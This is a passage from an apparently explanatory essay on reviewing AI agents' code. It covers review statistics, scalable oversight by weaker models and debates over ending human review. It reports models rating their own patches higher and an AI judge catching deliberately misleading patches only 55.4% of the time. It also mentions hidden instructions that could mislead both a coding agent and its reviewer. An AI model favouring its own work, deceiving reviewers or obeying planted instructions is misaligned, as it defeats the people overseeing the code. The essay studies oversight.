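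Song also cites research on more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice questions. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. If that holds for code review, mixing models may help less as the models improve.

Models may also favour their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own patches as more correct than identical patches credited to other models. A team can reduce this risk at no extra cost by starting the review in a new session that doesn't say who wrote the code. However, a new session won't help the model catch violations of a rule it never learned.

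### Who reviews agents' code now?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written PRs in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). It found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by AI agents. It also compared agents' and people's PRs within the projects that had both. The table gives the share of PRs in each group.

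| Recorded review | Agents' PRs, all projects | Agents' PRs, shared projects | People's PRs, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

The 84% probably reflects the projects more than the agents. In the shared projects, 69.9% of agents' PRs and 69.2% of people's PRs had no recorded human review. The figures also understate human review, because Duma and colleagues counted every PR without comments as unreviewed. If a maintainer read the whole diff and approved it without commenting, the PR would fall into the "none" row.

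In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of human comments on people's PRs. Counting human comments can therefore overstate how closely people examined agents' code.

Other counts differ widely. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), which introduced the dataset that Duma and colleagues used, reported that people alone reviewed 21.8% of agents' PRs, not 3.9%. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the figures for each project, so that large projects wouldn't dominate, and found that 34.5% of agents' merged PRs and 30.5% of people's had no human review. None of these studies supports a precise figure for how much agent-written code goes unread.

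Companies seem to use AI and human review together. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, so at least 29% must have said both.

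Manual review may not go very deep, since 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail. In addition, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not faults the tool missed.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) looked for identifiable AI reviewers on 2.83 million agent-written PRs. It found them on 8.8% of the PRs, and in 84% of those cases the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. The same product doesn't always mean the same model, since one product can run several models and different products can share one. For three of four products, reviews of their own PRs had about 60% more comments on average than reviews of other products' PRs, mostly because of a few PRs with very many comments. Products therefore don't seem to comment less on their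 own code, though the number of comments doesn't show whether they found the real faults.

### Does AI review make review better?

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed PRs in 207 open-source projects, from before AI review to the arrival of AI agents as reviewers. Decisions became faster in the two groups of projects that made little use of AI reviewers until agents arrived. In the group that moved to agents fastest, decision time per thousand changed lines fell by 4.5 days from 10.4 days. Decision time did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

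The researchers conclude that quality did not improve along with speed, but they measured quality by warning signs in the review process, not by faults in the code. Between 69% and 76% of PRs reviewed only by people had at least one such sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers. Most of the difference came from one sign, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's PRs. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will nearly always have this sign. Relying on one reviewer matters if it consistently misses certain problems, but the higher rate doesn't show that more bugs got through.

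How people behaved in the study is more worrying. In the fastest kinds of review, an agent usually summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, the person couldn't reproduce the bug but wrote that "the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged it.

According to Houck, Meta's RADAR system automatically reviewed more than 535,000 changes and approved over 331,000. Once merged, these changes were undone about a third as often as others and caused production incidents about one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts only changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones to people, so the lower rates could reflect which changes it accepts rather than how well it reviews them. A close human review of a random sample of RADAR's approvals would be a fairer test.

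### When a weaker reviewer can check a stronger agent

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Researchers have tried having AI models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, and training models to write answers that a smaller model can verify. Code review is a practical case of this problem, because a busy reviewer often can't follow everything a capable agent did.

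*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a weaker AI model can judge a stronger agent's code. It calls a disputed point "groundable" if an independent check, such as a test, can settle it. Most of the faulty patches in the paper's main set left something out, and omissions are hard to see in a diff. In one, an agent had to make Django reject any value other than true or false. It added a check for those two values in the right place, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the patched code still accepted 1.

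The table shows how well a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged about 120 patches by GPT-5.4 when it had different kinds of help.

| Help the reviewer had | Faulty patches rejected | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Organised notes on the change, not independently checked | 70% | 75% |
| Automatic checks first, with the reviewer judging only unresolved cases | 76% | 66% |
| Official test results | 98% | 0% |

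When given the official test results, two larger models judged every patch correctly. But those tests were also used to label patches as faulty, so the results gave the reviewers the answers. Even with this information, a 72-billion-parameter model rejected 47% of the good patches. Guo and colleagues present this performance as an upper limit, since a real team reviewing new code wouldn't have those test results.

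The middle row is closer to what a team could use. An AI model writes a test from the request, and the system keeps the test only if the original code fails it. The system then accepts the patch if the new code passes the test and rejects it otherwise. When the new code failed, the patch was faulty 82% of the time, and when it passed, the patch was good only 30% of the time. Neither result was very informative, because about three-quarters of all the patches were faulty. Few patches got a usable test. The system misjudged about a third of the patches it decided, while rejecting every patch would have misjudged about a quarter.

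The result is encouraging for scalable oversight by weak reviewers, but it also suggests that good checks will be hard to supply. Someone still has to know that 1 is a value worth testing, or that staff use the customer table. The agents in this study also made ordinary mistakes and weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the result may not carry over to an agent that hides what it is doing. Shen and colleagues cite a test in which an AI judge identified patches designed to mislead it with an average accuracy of only 55.4%.

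### The dispute over ending human review

StrongDM takes the most extreme position by forbidding humans to review code. According to Newman and colleagues, StrongDM and OpenAI have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. A company that bans human review has to judge software by testing how it behaves. The best argument for this is that customers depend on what software does, and tests can run on every change, while human reviewers skim. A ban also stops a team with poor tests from relying on a quick skim to catch problems.

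However, software can give the right result for the wrong reason. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology lab that asked an agent for the average speed of a group of fruit flies. The agent used the speed of a single fly, which happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the lab's automatic check. People found the mistake only by examining the agent's method. Tests on other groups of flies would probably have exposed it too, but the lab would have needed a reason to run them.

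Monperrus (2026) takes a more moderate view in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review faster than people can, and that requiring human review of every change is hard to defend on technical grounds. He would keep people for lasting design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The last exception could cover much ordinary software. It covers the shop's reset page because of the staff accounts, but a team that forgot to mention those accounts wouldn't know that the page needed human review.

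OWASP and Debian take the opposite side. Newman and colleagues report that their guidelines require human review for security and so that a person is responsible. For Debian, they cite a 2026 general resolution, a proposal that the project's members vote on. The security argument is strongest where AI models share a weakness. Hostile instructions hidden in a file might mislead both the agent that writes the code and the one that reviews it, but a person would at least find them odd, provided they read the file.

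*Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026), a reply to Houck, argues that teams have used review to solve the wrong problems. Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, says teams should instead compare solutions before building one, teach junior engineers by having them work alongside senior ones, and keep the design consistent by agreeing on it together and writing automatic checks for it. People would then review code only in exceptional cases, such as when a change crosses a security boundary or the team isn't confident about it. She also opposes replacing the human reviewer with an AI agent, because that speeds up a routine without anyone asking why it exists.

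Houck is concerned about the other purposes of review, which AI reviewers only partly serve. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers comment mostly on defects and improvements, while people also ask questions to understand the change, discuss testing and pass on knowledge. Houck still wants AI to handle routine checks, so that people can concentrate on the changes that need judgement rather than read everything. He reports that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review.

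Houck and Laycock therefore agree on most of the practical advice, but differ mainly on whether review is a good way to maintain a team's understanding of its code. Laycock is probably right that two people learn more by designing a reset page together than when one skims the other's finished diff. But pairing takes time too, and a team that drops review to save time may not spend that time on pairing. Neither Houck nor Laycock cites a comparison of teams that replaced review with pairing and teams that didn't.

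Review by exception also requires reviewers to recognise the exceptions, and 68% in the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Agreeing on a design beforehand doesn't solve this, because agents often leave out parts of an approved plan. A fixed rule, such as close human review of every change to logins, payments or customer data, is safer. A team that followed such a rule would read far less code than OWASP's rule requires, and would probably catch more of the serious faults than a team that skims everything.

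### What it takes to be responsible for an approval

One argument for human review is that someone might still have to answer for the result, even if AI reviewers caught as many faults as people. The weakness of this argument is that approving something doesn't give a person any control over it.

Passi and Singh describe such people as "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and these people absorb the blame for failures that others largely shaped. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight needs four things:

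- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the person can see and interpret what the agent did, including the steps in between.
- **Control:** the person can limit the agent's access and forbid certain actions.
- **Intervention:** the person can stop or correct the work in time.

Most of the agent products they examined put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping people understand the agents' work. Complete logs don't solve this problem. In one case they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart.

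Suppose the shop asks an engineer to approve the 1,000-line reset change in ten minutes, on a day with eight other PRs waiting. Reading it at the pace of IBM's inspections in the 1970s would take nearly seven hours. The engineer doesn't know the login code, and the manager has promised the page by the evening. If the links never expire and someone breaks into a customer's account, the record will show that the engineer approved the change, but not that they had no realistic chance of finding the fault. The manager who set the deadline had more control over the outcome than the engineer did.

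Responsibility can still make people more careful if they can act on it. An engineer who expects to answer for a failure has a reason to read the token code, ask for a test or refuse to approve, but needs time for the review and a manager who accepts refusals. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest its output, and treat that work as part of the job. Their fieldwork was in a biology lab, and they didn't test whether these measures reduce failures in software teams. Without them, though, an approver probably couldn't prevent many failures.

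It may work better to hold the person who requested a change responsible than the person who approved it, because the requester can choose the task, improve the instructions, add tests and ask for help. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% named the requester and 14% the approver. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for human review, people review that engineer's work until the record improves.

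Gill sells AI review and gave no figures on how well this works, but the rule places responsibility on someone who can change the outcome. The rule would be less fair to a new employee whose manager requires ten merged PRs a week. If the shop can't give anyone enough time to read the token code, it should record that no person reviewed it, and the manager who decided to release it should be held responsible for that decision.
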